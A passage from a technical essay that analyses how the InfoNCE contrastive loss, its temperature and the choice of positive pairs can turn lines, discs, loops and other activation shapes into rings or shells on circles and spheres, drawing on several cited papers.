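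If $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the density varies by 20% on either side of its average. With one dense side ($k = 1$), the increase is 0.009 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.010 at $\tau = 0.1$. With three dense regions ($k = 3$), it is 0.002 at $\tau = 0.5$ but 0.009 at $\tau = 0.1$.

The temperature also sets how much the repulsion term blurs the points. Wang and Isola showed that, for a finite dataset, this term amounts to a standard estimate of how concentrated the points are. The estimate replaces each point with a smooth bump, adds the bumps together and averages the logarithm of the total height at the points. The bumps are roughly $\sqrt{\tau}$ radians wide, which is about 41° at $\tau = 0.5$ and 18° at $\tau = 0.1$. Six clusters 60° apart blur into a nearly even ring at $\tau = 0.5$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the gaps stay visible, and the repulsion term is 0.28 higher than for points spread evenly around the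 circle.

Lowering the temperature without limit doesn't keep improving the spread, however. The word "temperature" comes from physics, and *Asymptotic and Finite-Time Guarantees for Langevin-Based Temperature Annealing in InfoNCE* (2026) treats the probabilities in InfoNCE as a Gibbs distribution, which gives the chance of finding a physical system in each of its possible states. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the candidate most similar to the anchor. Wang and Liu showed that the loss then approaches

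$$\frac{1}{\tau}\max(s_{\max} - s_+,\ 0)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the similarity of the nearest negative. This is zero as soon as the positive is closer to the anchor than any negative is, and after that nothing pushes the points towards even coverage. When Wang and Liu trained a model directly on this limiting loss, it learned nothing useful.

Wang and Liu also trained encoders with the ordinary loss at a range of temperatures on CIFAR-10, the related collection CIFAR-100, and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They measured evenness with the Gaussian potential, and in all three collections the outputs became less even as the temperature rose. They then compared two CIFAR-10 encoders using t-SNE, a method that places neighbouring points close together in a plane. The encoder with $\tau = 0.07$ spread the photographs more evenly, while the one with $\tau = 0.2$ formed local groups with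 gaps between them.

Wang and Liu call this a dilemma because an anchor's nearest negatives are often samples of the same kind, and a low temperature pushes exactly those away. The same problem arises in plotting, where lowering the temperature can make a ring or shell look smoother and more complete while hiding groups that exist in the activations.

### When the encoder can't cover the surface

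Wang and Isola's result about repulsion assumes that a perfectly uniform encoder exists. They say one is guaranteed to exist if the data have at least $D - 1$ dimensions and a bounded density, which means the data can't be concentrated on isolated points or on thin curves and surfaces.

Data that lie along a single curve don't meet these conditions for $D = 3$. An ordinary neural network stretches a curve by a limited factor, and so does normalisation as long as the raw output stays away from the origin. A path of finite length through the activations therefore becomes a path on the sphere that also has finite length, and so has no area. The path could still wind around the sphere many times and leave only small gaps, which would bring the repulsion term close to its minimum. For $D = 2$, an encoder can wrap a curve once around the circle and cover it evenly, even if the curve's ends don't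 meet in the original data.

With a finite dataset, perfect alignment and perfect uniformity are incompatible. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 photographs and the positive pairs come from random alterations. Perfect alignment sends all the alterations of one photograph to the same point, so there are at most 1,000 distinct points, with empty gaps between them. This hardly matters in a plot, because 1,000 equally spaced points on a circle are only 0.36° apart and look like an unbroken ring.

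The conflict is more serious with other rules for choosing positives. If each moment in a recording is a positive for the next one, perfect alignment requires every two consecutive moments to share a point, which collapses the whole recording to one point. Repulsion is highest in that arrangement, so training produces a compromise in which neighbouring moments are close together but not at the same point.

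### The best positions for a limited number of points

The proof for the circle deals with smooth distributions, but a plot shows a finite number of points. Cohn and Kumar (2006), in *Universally optimal distribution of points on spheres*, prove that $N$ points on a circle have the lowest total energy at the corners of a regular polygon whenever the energy of each pair is a completely monotonic function of the squared distance between them. Such a function decreases with distance, and its successive derivatives alternate in sign.

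The Gaussian potential is $e^{-cr}$, where $r$ is the squared distance between two points, and this function is completely monotonic for any positive $c$. By the theorem, equal spacing minimises the Gaussian potential on the circle at every temperature and for every number of points. The theorem applies to a plain sum over pairs, so it doesn't quite cover InfoNCE, which takes a logarithm for each anchor.

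There is no such general answer for the sphere. Cohn (2016), in *Packing, coding, and ground states*, lists all the cases in which a single arrangement is best for every completely monotonic energy:

- two points at opposite ends of a diameter
- three points in an equilateral triangle on the equator
- four points at the corners of a regular tetrahedron
- six points at the corners of a regular octahedron
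- twelve points at the corners of a regular icosahedron.

The cube is not on this list, despite its symmetry. Rotating one of its faces moves that face's corners farther from the corners of the opposite face, so eight points have a better arrangement than the cube. More generally, *Experimental study of energy-minimizing point configurations on spheres* notes that every number of points has an arrangement that maximizes the minimum distance, but that such arrangements are rarely best for every energy.

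Five is the smallest number of points for which the best arrangement depends on the energy. One candidate has a point at each pole and a triangle on the equator, and the other has a point at one pole and a square in the opposite hemisphere. We can compare them by adding up $e^{s/\tau}$ over the ten pairs, with the square at the height that minimizes the total. At $\tau = 0.5$ the total is lower with the triangle (7.24 versus 7.30), but at $\tau = 0.1$ it is lower with the square (5.82 versus 6.02). Cohn conjectures that one of these two arrangements is always the best for five points, but there was no complete proof when he wrote.

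The best-known problem of this kind is the Thomson problem, which the physicist J. J. Thomson posed in 1904. The goal is to find the arrangement of electrons on a sphere with the lowest total energy, where each pair has an energy of one divided by their distance. Mathematicians still don't know the answer for every number of electrons, and adding a single electron can produce a very different arrangement. Cohn compares the lowest-energy arrangements known for 43 and 44 points. When the energy function changes slightly, the arrangement of 44 points can change in only one way, because its symmetry fixes everything else, while the arrangement of 43 points can change in 21 independent ways.

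A search for the best arrangement can also get stuck in one that no small movement improves. Cohn and Kumar describe simulations on the sphere in four dimensions. For 24 points with energy $1/r$, more than 90% of random starts ended in an arrangement with an energy of about 334.1, slightly above 334, the lowest energy they knew of. For 120 points with the same energy, experiments suggested that there are more than five thousand distinct arrangements that no small movement improves.

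These difficulties affect the fine pattern of the points far more than the overall shape. Wang and Isola showed that, as the number of points grows, the arrangements that minimise the Gaussian potential approach even coverage of the whole sphere. A shell of several thousand points can therefore look the same after every training run even if its points are arranged differently. Rotating the whole shell doesn't change the loss, so a given activation vector may land near the top in one run and near the bottom in the next.

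## How attraction produces loops, arcs and rings

Repulsion spreads the points evenly, and attraction determines which point goes where. The repulsion term can't determine this, because it would stay the same if we shuffled evenly spaced points among their positions on a circle. Together, the two terms can turn data that contain no loop into an almost closed ring.

### A line on a circle

Take a quantity $t$ that runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally common, such as the position along a straight corridor. Its two ends are as far apart as any two values can be. The positive for each value lies a fixed offset $\delta$ away, on whichever side there is room. Suppose the encoder spreads the range evenly over a total angle $\Phi$, so that the value $t$ lands at the angle $\Phi t$ and the two members of a positive pair are $\Phi\delta$ apart. The loss for very many negatives, which Wang and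 Isola derived, then depends on $\Phi$ alone:

$$L(\Phi) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\cos(\Phi\delta) + \int_0^1 \log\left(\int_0^1 e^{\cos(\Phi(t-t'))/\tau}\,dt'\right)dt$$

The following table gives its value at $\tau = 0.5$ with an offset of 5% of the range.

| Total angle | Attraction term | Repulsion term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −2.000 | 2.000 | 0.000 |
| 90° | −1.994 | 1.691 | −0.303 |
| 180° | −1.975 | 1.263 | −0.712 |
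| 270° | −1.945 | 0.955 | −0.990 |
| 343° | −1.911 | 0.828 | −1.083 |
| 360° | −1.902 | 0.824 | −1.078 |
| 720° | −1.618 | 0.824 | −0.794 |

Stretching the line from a single point to a full circle lowers the repulsion term by 1.18 and raises the attraction term by only 0.10. All the points repel each other, including the two ends, but the middle of the line pushes both ends round the circle until they meet on the far side. Attraction doesn't keep the ends apart, because it acts only on positive pairs.

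A collapsed line starts to open when repulsion lowers the loss more than attraction raises it. For a small angle $\Phi$, attraction raises the loss by $\Phi^2\delta^2/(2\tau)$, and repulsion lowers it by $\Phi^2/(12\tau)$ because two random values have a mean squared difference of 1/6. The temperature cancels out, so the line opens if $\delta^2$ is below 1/6, which means an offset below about 41% of the range. More generally, the line opens whenever positive pairs have a smaller mean squared difference than random pairs, which is true for almost any sensible pairing rule.

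### The gap between the ends

The loss in the table is lowest at 343°, slightly short of a full turn. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the circle that the line leaves empty. Opening a small gap brings every positive pair slightly closer together, which lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The gap also makes the points less evenly spread, but this raises the loss only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough gap always lowers the loss overall.

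To find the cost, consider an anchor at an angle $\alpha$ from the gap. The gap removes a share of about $\varepsilon\,e^{\cos\alpha/\tau}/I_0(1/\tau)$ from its surroundings, while the remaining points become denser by a factor of $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. Expanding the logarithm and averaging over the occupied part of the circle gives a repulsion term of about $\log I_0(1/\tau) + K\varepsilon^2$, where

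$$K = \frac{e^{1/\tau}}{I_0(1/\tau)} - \frac{1}{2} - \frac{I_0(2/\tau)}{2\,I_0(1/\tau)^2}$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, $K$ is 1.65. Now let $a = 2\pi\delta$, the angle between positives when the line covers the full circle. Expanding the attraction term to second order as well and minimising the sum gives

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{a\sin a}{2K\tau + a^2\cos a}$$

This comes to a gap of 0.86° for an offset of 1% and 20° for an offset of 5%. Minimising the full loss numerically gives 0.85° and 17°. The estimate is too high at 5% because the cost of a gap also has a term in $\varepsilon^3$, with a coefficient of about 4.8, which matters once the gap is wide. For larger offsets it's better to use the full loss throughout:

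| Offset | Angle covered | Gap between the ends | Angle between positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 359° | 0.85° | 3.6° |
| 5% | 343° | 17° | 17° |
| 10% | about 310° | about 50° | about 31° |
| 20% | about 190° | about 170° | about 38° |

The researcher's choice of offset can determine whether a line looks like a ring or an arc. With a 1% offset, the line's two ends, which represent the most different values in the data, are a quarter as far apart as a positive pair. Loop-detection software could easily treat the line as closed. With a 20% offset, the same line forms an arc that covers little more than half the circle.

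The temperature has less effect. With a 1% offset, the gap is 0.75° at $\tau = 1$ and 1.5° at $\tau = 0.1$. Lowering the temperature multiplies the pull between positives by $1/\tau$, but the loss added by the gap grows more slowly, roughly as the square root of $1/\tau$.

All these figures assume that the encoder spreads the line evenly over the angle it covers. For a given total angle, even spacing is best for attraction, because the penalty for separating a pair grows with the square of the separation. But repulsion pushes a few more points towards the ends, where the gap leaves more room. A real encoder can space the points this way, which may change the width of the gap somewhat.

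### Why one turn beats two

A line could also wind around the circle twice. The points would still cover the circle evenly, so the repulsion term would be 0.824, as for one turn. But the members of each positive pair would be twice as far apart. With a 5% offset, the angle between them would be 36° instead of 18°, which would raise the loss from −1.078 to −0.794.

For $m$ full turns, the attraction term is $-\cos(2\pi m\delta)/\tau$. One turn therefore has a lower loss than two for every offset $\delta$ below a third of the range, at any temperature. For small offsets, any angle beyond 360°, such as one and a half turns, makes attraction worse without improving repulsion, because the repulsion term on a circle cannot fall below its value for even coverage, which one turn already achieves.

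With very large offsets the order reverses. If each value's positive is half the range away, two turns put both members of every pair on the same point. This pairing rule would be strange for a recording, but it shows that the number of turns depends on how values are paired.

### A path on a sphere

With $D = 3$ the line has more room but can't cover the whole sphere. *On the lower bounds for the spherical cap discrepancy* (2025) gives a lower limit on how unevenly a path of finite length must cover the sphere. It measures unevenness by comparing the share of the path inside a circular cap with the cap's share of the sphere's area. A longer path can wind through more of the sphere, but it also moves the positives further apart.

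The simplest candidate is a ring around the equator, which at $\tau = 0.5$ has a repulsion term about 0.23 above that of an even shell. Suppose the ring, ignoring its small gap, begins to wobble up and down $k$ times per turn, so that its height at longitude $\theta$ is $\eta\sin k\theta$ for some small $\eta$. To second order in $\eta$, the loss changes by

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2\tau}\left[(\cos a - \cos ka) - \frac{I_1 - I_k}{I_0}\right]$$

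where the Bessel functions are evaluated at $1/\tau$. The first part in the brackets is the cost to attraction and the second is the gain from repulsion. For $k = 1$ both are zero, because that wobble only tilts the ring. For $k = 2$ at $\tau = 0.5$ the gain is 0.396, which exceeds the cost for every offset below 8.7%. The corresponding limit is 8.0% at $\tau = 1$ and 4.9% at $\tau = 0.1$. Below these limits, a flat ring isn't even the best arrangement among its close neighbours, since a slight wobble lowers the loss.

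A larger wobble of this kind produces a curve like the seam of a tennis ball:

$$(p\cos\theta + q\cos 3\theta,\;\; p\sin\theta - q\sin 3\theta,\;\; 2\sqrt{pq}\,\sin 2\theta)$$

With $p = 0.789$ and $q = 0.211$, the seam is about 1.53 times as long as the equator. If the line's values are evenly spaced in $\theta$, the seam's repulsion term at $\tau = 0.5$ is 0.626, compared with 0.824 for the ring and 0.595 for the shell. Moving from the ring to the seam therefore achieves about 87% of the reduction that covering the whole sphere would bring.

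| Offset | Loss for the ring | Loss for the seam |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.172 | −1.365 |
| 5% | −1.078 | −1.149 |
| 10% | −0.794 | −0.559 |

The two are equal at an offset of about 6%. At smaller offsets, even longer curves may do better than the seam, but not by much. At an offset of 1%, a gently bending curve more than about three times as long as the equator would lose more in attraction than it could gain in repulsion, even if it covered the sphere perfectly.

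Mathematicians have studied how long a curve must be to cover a sphere with a given degree of evenness, though not for InfoNCE. *t-design curves and mobile sampling on the sphere* (2023) defines a $t$-design curve as a closed curve along which every polynomial of degree up to $t$ has the same average as over the whole sphere. Here $t$ is a whole number, not a position on the line. Great circles, such as the equator, are the shortest such curves for degree 1. *Short spherical t-design curves* (King and Mixon, 2026) proves a lower bound on the length for every degree, and on an ordinary sphere this bound grows in proportion to $t$.

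Their argument is easiest to follow for degree 2. The three coordinates must average zero along the curve, be uncorrelated with one another and each have a mean square of 1/3. Only two independent waves, a sine and a cosine, complete exactly one cycle along a closed curve, so the third coordinate has to vary at least twice as fast. The curve must therefore be at least $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) times as long as the equator. The tennis-ball seam meets the degree-2 conditions when its values are evenly spaced in $\theta$, and its length is not far above this bound. King and Mixon used numerical optimisation to find a candidate for the shortest such curve on the ordinary sphere, but they only conjecture that it is the shortest.

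Magnetic resonance imaging involves a similar compromise, because a short path saves scanning time while a long one samples more of the space. In *Curve Based Approximation of Measures on Manifolds by Discrepancy Minimization*, Ehler, Gräf and colleagues (2019) proved how quickly the error in approximating a target distribution with a curve falls as the curve is allowed to grow longer. On a surface such as the sphere, the guaranteed error for an arbitrary target is inversely proportional to the length, provided the points may be distributed unevenly along the curve. The error falls faster for smooth targets, such as even coverage. The results also hold for open curves, so they apply to a line with two free ends.

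None of these results identifies the curve that minimises InfoNCE for a given offset and temperature. The calculations above compare only a few shapes, and they assume an encoder flexible enough to produce any of them. They do suggest that small offsets favour a winding curve and large ones favour a ring or an arc. Low temperatures make the flat ring stable at smaller offsets, but they also favour finer coverage when the offset is small enough for winding to lower the loss.

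On a sphere, a line could also spiral from one pole to the other, which would keep its ends far apart. So when the offset is small, a line has to bring its ends together on a circle but not on a sphere. A clean ring in a three-dimensional plot therefore needs a further explanation, such as a large offset, a stiff encoder or a loop in the data.

### Pairs with weights

So far each pair has either counted as positive or not. Some contrastive methods give every pair a weight instead. Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier (2026), in *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning*, studied this more general loss. For $n$ samples with weights $w_{ij}$ and similarities $s_{ij}$, it is

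$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq i}w_{ik}}\,\log\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

For each anchor, dividing its partners' weights by their total gives one probability distribution, and the softmax of the similarities gives another. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two, which is lowest when they are equal. Vock and colleagues proved that, with positive symmetric weights, this happens exactly when $s_{ij} = \log w_{ij} + c$ for a single constant $c$. The weights therefore prescribe the similarity of every pair, and training must find points with those similarities. Finding points from a list of their distances is a distance geometry problem, which may have no solution.

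One popular choice, called y-Aware, compares the samples' labels $y_i$ by straight-line distance and their outputs by angle. The weights are $w_{ij} = e^{-\|y_i-y_j\|^2}$ and the similarities are $\cos(z_i,z_j)/\tau$. Vock and colleagues proved that, with enough samples, the ideal similarities would have to satisfy

$$\cos(z_i,z_j) = 1 - \tau\|y_i-y_j\|^2$$

For two points on the unit sphere, the squared straight-line distance is $2 - 2\cos(z_i,z_j)$, which here equals $2\tau\|y_i-y_j\|^2$. The plotted points would therefore have to be an exact copy of the labels, scaled by $\sqrt{2\tau}$, which is possible only if the labels lie on a hypersphere. Single-number labels lie on a straight line, which meets a circle or sphere in at most two points, so they cannot reach the ideal if they take three or more distinct values.

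The size of the misfit depends on the range of the labels. With labels of 0, 1 and 2 and $\tau = 0.1$, neighbouring points should be 0.447 apart in a straight line and the two outer points 0.894 apart. If neighbours on a circle are 0.447 apart, the outer points are 0.872 apart, which is close to the target. Once the labels span more than about 4.5 units, the target distance between the outer points exceeds the diameter of the circle, and severe distortion is unavoidable.

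Vock and colleagues describe two consistent alternatives. The first uses straight-line distance for both labels and outputs, with $s_{ij} = -\|z_i-z_j\|^2$ and no normalisation. If the encoder has at least as many outputs as each label has numbers, the ideal embedding is a copy of the labels, unique apart from rotations, reflections and shifts. Labels that lie on a line therefore form a straight line in the plot.

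The second alternative, X-CLR, uses angles for both. Its weights are $e^{\cos(y_i,y_j)/\tau'}$, where $\tau'$ is a separate temperature for the labels. It can reach its ideal if the label has fewer numbers than the output and $\tau$ is no larger than $\tau'$. The ideal point for each sample is

$$z_i = \left(\frac{y_i}{\|y_i\|},\; \sqrt{\tau'/\tau - 1},\; 0, \dots, 0\right)$$

before normalisation. For labels of two numbers and $D = 3$, this places all the points on a circle of latitude, at the equator if the temperatures are equal and nearer a pole if $\tau$ is smaller. If the directions of the labels go all the way round, the ideal embedding is a complete ring on the sphere. Here the weights prescribe a ring even though an even shell would have less repulsion. The ring comes from comparing the labels by direction, since a filled disc of labels would produce it too.

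### Stroke thickness on a circle and in a plane

Vock and colleagues tested the mismatch on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They used the thickness of the pen stroke as the label, a single number that varies along a line. A network with three convolutional layers mapped each image to two numbers. With cosine similarity and $\tau = 0.1$, the embedding bent the line of thicknesses onto a circle. When they replaced cosine similarity with squared straight-line distance, the encoder recovered the line.

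They scored the second result with the Procrustes $r^2$. This measure rotates, reflects and shifts the learned points to fit the target as well as possible, then gives the share of the target's variance they account for. An exact copy scores 1, and the corrected embedding scored 0.85. They show the cosine result only as a picture, without a score. The comparison still isolates the cause well, because both plots use the same images and labels and only the similarity measure in the loss differs.

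In a related test, they used both thickness and slant as labels and straight-line distances throughout. The plane of labels fitted into the two outputs, with a Procrustes $r^2$ of about 0.96. When they added the digit's identity as a label, the target needed 11 dimensions. With only two outputs, $r^2$ was about 0.93 within each digit but 0.46 for the whole plot. An encoder with too few outputs can thus arrange neighbours correctly while getting the large-scale layout wrong. The line on a circle is similar, since every short stretch is in the right order and only the distance between far-apart values is badly wrong.

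### Categories, and the use of a third dimension

If the labels are categories and the weights are 1 within a category and 0 otherwise, attraction pulls each category toward a single point. Vock and colleagues proved that this collapse is optimal when there are no more categories than outputs. The points are equally far apart if the categories are equally common; otherwise, the rarer categories sit closer together. With $D = 3$ and three equally common categories, the points form a triangle with its corners 120° apart on a great circle. A real encoder rarely collapses a category completely, so the plot may show three arcs that look like a broken ring.

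The theorem doesn't cover cases such as the 26 emotions that Wu and colleagues embedded in three dimensions. With so many categories, the points can't all be equally far apart.

In *Soft Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Discovery of Phases of Matter* (2026), Beneš, Baláž and colleagues compared hard and graded pairing in a simulated crystal. They used 6,000 low-energy states of a model inspired by lead zirconate, a material whose electric dipoles can line up, cancel one another or vanish. They summarised each state with 15 physical measurements. For hard pairing, they grouped the states by these measurements and treated two states from the same group as a positive pair. For graded pairing, they gave every pair a similarity between 0 and 1. The encoder normalised its outputs in both cases.

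With hard pairing and $D = 2$, the states formed clusters on different arcs of the circle. With $D = 3$, the points still lay almost exactly in a plane, which cuts the sphere in a circle, so the third output added nothing. With graded pairing, the points varied slightly but consistently in a third direction, which helped to separate two dipole arrangements that overlapped in two dimensions. Beneš and colleagues trained each kind of encoder ten times at several output dimensions. With 12 outputs, the two main directions contained 99.996% of the variance under hard pairing and 99.278% under graded pairing, so both embeddings were close to flat.

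Graded pairing also produced an arc because the polarisation shrinks continuously to zero as the model moves from its polarised phase to its unpolarised one. The graded encoder placed these states along the arc, with the unpolarised states at its end, whereas the hard encoder separated the two phases more clearly.

These results don't transfer directly to InfoNCE, because Beneš and colleagues used a different loss. Theirs pushes a negative pair apart only until the straight-line distance between the two points is 1, which corresponds to an angle of 60° on the unit circle. The hard encoder ended with five clusters, and a circle has room for five clusters at least 60° apart. This may explain why the encoder made so little use of a third dimension. InfoNCE keeps pushing negative pairs apart beyond that distance, so spreading the clusters over the sphere would lower its loss.

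### Activation paths with pairs close in time

An encoder for a language model's activations often has to be trained without labels, using only the order of the activations in time. Pairing each activation with the one a fixed number of steps later gives those pairs a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. In the framework of Vock and colleagues, a weight of 0 requires a similarity of minus infinity, which is impossible on a circle or sphere. They leave training without explicit labels as an open problem, but the case of a line on a circle shows what can happen. The loss treats an activation two steps after the paired activation the same as one a thousand steps after it, and has no term that keeps the beginning of the path away from the end.

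In the earlier story of twenty sentences, where the positive is the next sentence, the offset is 5% if each sentence takes up a twentieth of the path. On a circle at $\tau = 0.5$, consecutive sentences would be about 17° apart. An extra gap of about 17° between the last sentence and the first would put those two about 34° apart. That is only about two steps in the plot, although they are nineteen steps apart in the story.

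Longer paths close more tightly. For small offsets at this temperature, the gap is about $150\,\delta^2$ radians. A response of 15,000 tokens with positives ten tokens apart has a gap of about 0.004°, less than the distance between two consecutive tokens. If the offset varies from pair to pair, the gap depends on the average of $\delta^2$, so a few long offsets can widen it considerably.

This assumes that an activation vector indicates how far along the path it lies. The encoder receives the activations but not the time, so if the model returns to a similar state later in the text, the encoder will tend to place the two moments close together. A clean wrapped line is most likely when something in the activations drifts steadily from start to finish. If many stories share such a drift, an encoder trained on all of them could produce one ring on which the endings lie next to the beginnings,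 even if no story's activations return to where they started.

The pressure to wrap would disappear if the weights fell off gradually with the time between two moments and the distances between outputs were measured in a straight line. But by the theorem for that combination, the ideal embedding would then be a copy of the label, time. The plot would be a straight line for any activations from which the encoder could recover the time, including activations that go round a loop.

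## What happens to source shapes that do not fit

A line mapped onto a circle keeps its order and loses only the distance between its ends. Activations can also fill a disc, form a loop, branch, or fall into separate groups. Only some of these shapes fit on a circle or a sphere.

The limits come from continuity. An ordinary neural network is continuous, so a small enough change in the activation vector changes the raw output only slightly. Dividing by length is also continuous, except at the origin, where a vector has no direction. If a shape doesn't fit, the encoder can glue it by sending distant states to the same point, or tear it by sending neighbouring states to distant points. A strict tear requires a raw output of zero, but a very steep change can look like a tear in a plot.

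A shape fits perfectly if it is homeomorphic to the circle or sphere. *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* (2026) defines two shapes as homeomorphic if some continuous one-to-one map between them has a continuous inverse. Homeomorphic shapes have the same Betti numbers. Wang and Isola proved their theorem on even coverage for all measurable encoders, including discontinuous ones, which can tear a shape. A continuous encoder may therefore be unable to reach the arrangement with the least repulsion.

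| Source shape | On a circle | On a sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Disc | Glues distant states or tears the middle | Fits, but full coverage draws the whole rim to one point |
| Closed loop | Fits exactly | Fits as a curve |
| Sphere | Glues at least one pair of opposite points | Fits exactly |
| Torus | Keeps at most one of its two angles | Glues or tears |
| Branching tree | Lays branches over each other | Fits |
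| Equidistant clusters | At most 3 | At most 4 |

### A disc

If the activations fill a disc and the encoder maps it continuously to a circle, we can take the angle assigned to the disc's centre, follow a route to any other point, and add the changes in angle along the way. The totals for two routes to the same point can differ only by whole turns. But we can continuously deform one route into the other within the disc, and the total changes gradually as we do, so it can't jump by a whole turn and the two totals must be equal. Every point of the disc therefore has a single total angle $\theta$, which is an ordinary number on a line.

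This number, $\theta$, has a lowest and a highest value on the disc and takes every value in between. If the encoder covers the whole circle, the range is at least 360°, so two points have values exactly 360° apart and land in the same place. Those points are not neighbours in any useful sense, since the encoder sends every path between them all the way round the circle. The encoder also merges whole curves of states, because all points with the same $\theta$ share a position in the plot, just as all points on a contour line share a height.

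The simplest encoder of this kind uses only the horizontal position on the disc. It maps each vertical line to a single point on the circle, and the left and right edges of the disc meet on the circle's far side.

A second, even simpler encoder returns the position measured from the centre of the disc. Normalisation then maps each spoke of the disc to a single point and the rim to a complete ring. This tears the disc in the middle, where neighbouring states end up on opposite sides of the ring.

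Both encoders can cover the circle evenly, so they have the same repulsion term and differ only in attraction. On a disc of radius 1, with positives a small distance $\delta$ apart in a random direction, the average of $1 - \cos$ over positive pairs is about $3\delta^2$ for the strips and $\frac{\delta^2}{2}\log\frac{4}{\delta}$ for the spokes, ignoring effects at the rim. At $\delta = 0.05$, these are 0.0075 and 0.0055, so the spokes have the lower loss. The strips do better only when positives are less than about 1% of the radius apart. The spokes tear the disc at its centre, but few activations lie there, so the tear adds little to the loss. An encoder whose raw output is just a copy of a filled disc can therefore produce a perfect ring, even though the disc has no loop.

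A disc fits on a sphere as a cap, without gluing or tearing. Repulsion then stretches the cap. If a point at distance $r$ from the centre of the disc lands at an angle of $2\arcsin r$ from the north pole, the disc covers the whole sphere evenly and its entire rim meets at the south pole, just as the two ends of a line meet when it wraps around a circle. Attraction works against closing the last hole because the stretching increases towards the rim. A small step outwards at $r = 0.9$ moves the output 2.3 times as far as the same step at the centre. A trained encoder will therefore probably leave a hole at the pole, but a small hole could easily go unnoticed in a scatter plot, and the disc would look like a shell.

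### A closed loop

A loop of activations can wrap once around the circle without losing information. As a point travels around the loop, the direction of the raw output makes a whole number of turns, called the winding number. If the output is a faithful copy of the loop, the winding number is 1 or −1.

Training may not find this copy. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (2023) describes a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data to a few numbers and reconstructs the data from them, trained on images of an L-shaped tile at every rotation. These images form a true loop, and the encoder's last step projected its output onto the unit circle. In some trained encoders, the curve before projection crossed itself like a figure 8, and the projection onto the circle had jumps. Such errors persist because the winding number, which counts how many times the curve before projection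 goes around the origin, can't change while that curve avoids the origin. An encoder that starts with the wrong number has to move part of the curve across the origin to correct it. A real loop can therefore appear in a plot as broken or doubled arcs.

Because the raw output winds once round the origin as the input goes round the loop, the encoder must also return zero somewhere on any disc-shaped surface that has the loop as its edge, like a soap film on a wire. If the loop shrinks across this surface to a single point, the number of turns falls from one to zero, since the output for a single point doesn't move. That number can only change when the loop crosses a place where the raw output is zero. Near at least one such place, inputs that are almost identical land far apart on the circle.

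In a space of 4,096 dimensions, infinitely many films span a loop, and each contains a point where both raw outputs are zero. Because two equations must hold at these points, they typically form a set of 4,094 dimensions that passes through the loop like a rod through a hoop. They do no harm if the activations stay away from them. Activations that come close, because of noise or because someone feeds the encoder new text, land on arbitrary parts of the ring. Their raw outputs are very short, so they are easy to find if the researcher has saved the lengths from before normalisation.

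A loop on a sphere can lie flat as a ring or wind like the seam of a tennis ball, and so can a line.

### A sphere and a torus

A sphere of activations has two dimensions and a circle has one, so a continuous map from the sphere to the circle must send some distinct points to the same place. Even some pair of opposite points must merge. This follows from the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which applies to every continuous map from a sphere to the plane, because a circle lies in the plane.

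The proof for a circle is short. Any route on a sphere can be continuously deformed into any other with the same ends, so the encoder again gives every point $x$ a definite total angle $\theta(x)$. Let $g(x) = \theta(x) - \theta(-x)$, where $-x$ is the point opposite $x$. Since $g(-x) = -g(x)$, $g$ must be zero somewhere on any route from $x$ to $-x$, and the point where it is zero has the same angle as its opposite. Half of any great circle is such a route, so every great circle contains a pair of opposite points with the same angle.

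The encoder can tear the source shape instead of mapping it continuously. If it keeps only the longitude of each point on a sphere, the points cover the circle evenly and most neighbours stay together, but those around each pole scatter over the whole circle. A researcher who sets $D = 2$ then sees a ring, although the activations form a shell.

A circle can display either the angle around a torus's central hole or the angle around its tube, but not both. Showing one angle doesn't require tearing the torus, but each point in the plot then represents a whole loop of states. The pairing rule determines which angle appears. If the activations cover the torus evenly, either angle covers the circle evenly, so the repulsion loss is the same for both, while the attraction loss is lower for the angle that changes less between positives. Two researchers who pair samples from the same recording at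 different time offsets could therefore see different loops.

A torus doesn't fit on a sphere either. A continuous one-to-one map between two closed surfaces must be a homeomorphism, but a torus and a sphere are not homeomorphic because their Betti numbers differ (1,2,1 for the torus and 1,0,1 for the sphere). *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding* (2018) makes the general point that a one-to-one encoder has to be discontinuous if the shape of the data cannot be embedded in the output space.

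Suppose the raw output is a torus (the surface of a doughnut) centred on the origin, with a tube of radius 1 whose middle line is 2 from the centre. Normalisation turns the torus into a band around the equator that reaches 30° north and south and covers half of the sphere. Each direction inside the band represents two states, one on the inner side of the tube and one on the outer side. The plot looks like a thick ring, and the loop around the tube has disappeared. A different encoder could stretch the torus over the whole sphere by collapsing one loop of each kind to a single point, which would remove both loops.

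Spreading the points more strongly doesn't make a source shape fit an output space that doesn't suit it. *Hyperspherical Variational Auto-Encoders* (2018) describes a similar trade-off for circular data in an autoencoder with a flat output space, where a stronger push to fill the space leads to instability and discontinuity. With a spherical output space, the model recovered the circle almost perfectly.

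### A branching tree

A tree could arise when a language model writes several continuations of the same text. In the simplest case, three branches of equal length meet at a junction. The tree contains no loop, so a continuous encoder again assigns each point a total angle on a number line. From the junction, the angle can only go up or down, so at least two of the three branches must overlap unless the encoder maps one of them to a single point.

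Suppose one branch goes clockwise and the other two go anticlockwise together. For the branches to cover the circle evenly, the single branch must take up 120° and the overlapping pair 240°. The plot is then a ring in which the two overlapping branches are indistinguishable and the tips of all three branches meet on the far side.

If the raw output is a flat Y with straight branches that meet at the origin, all points on a branch have the same direction. Each branch therefore shrinks to a dot, and the tree looks like three clusters.

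A branching shape fits on a sphere, because any finite tree can be drawn there without crossing itself. The three branches still leave the junction in different directions, and there is room for repulsion to push their tips apart.

### Separate clusters

A continuous encoder can place separate clusters anywhere, so the constraint on them is distance. Equally common classes should end up equally far apart, and $K$ equidistant points, which form a regular simplex, need $K - 1$ dimensions. Two points fit on a line, three form a triangle in a plane and four form a tetrahedron in space.

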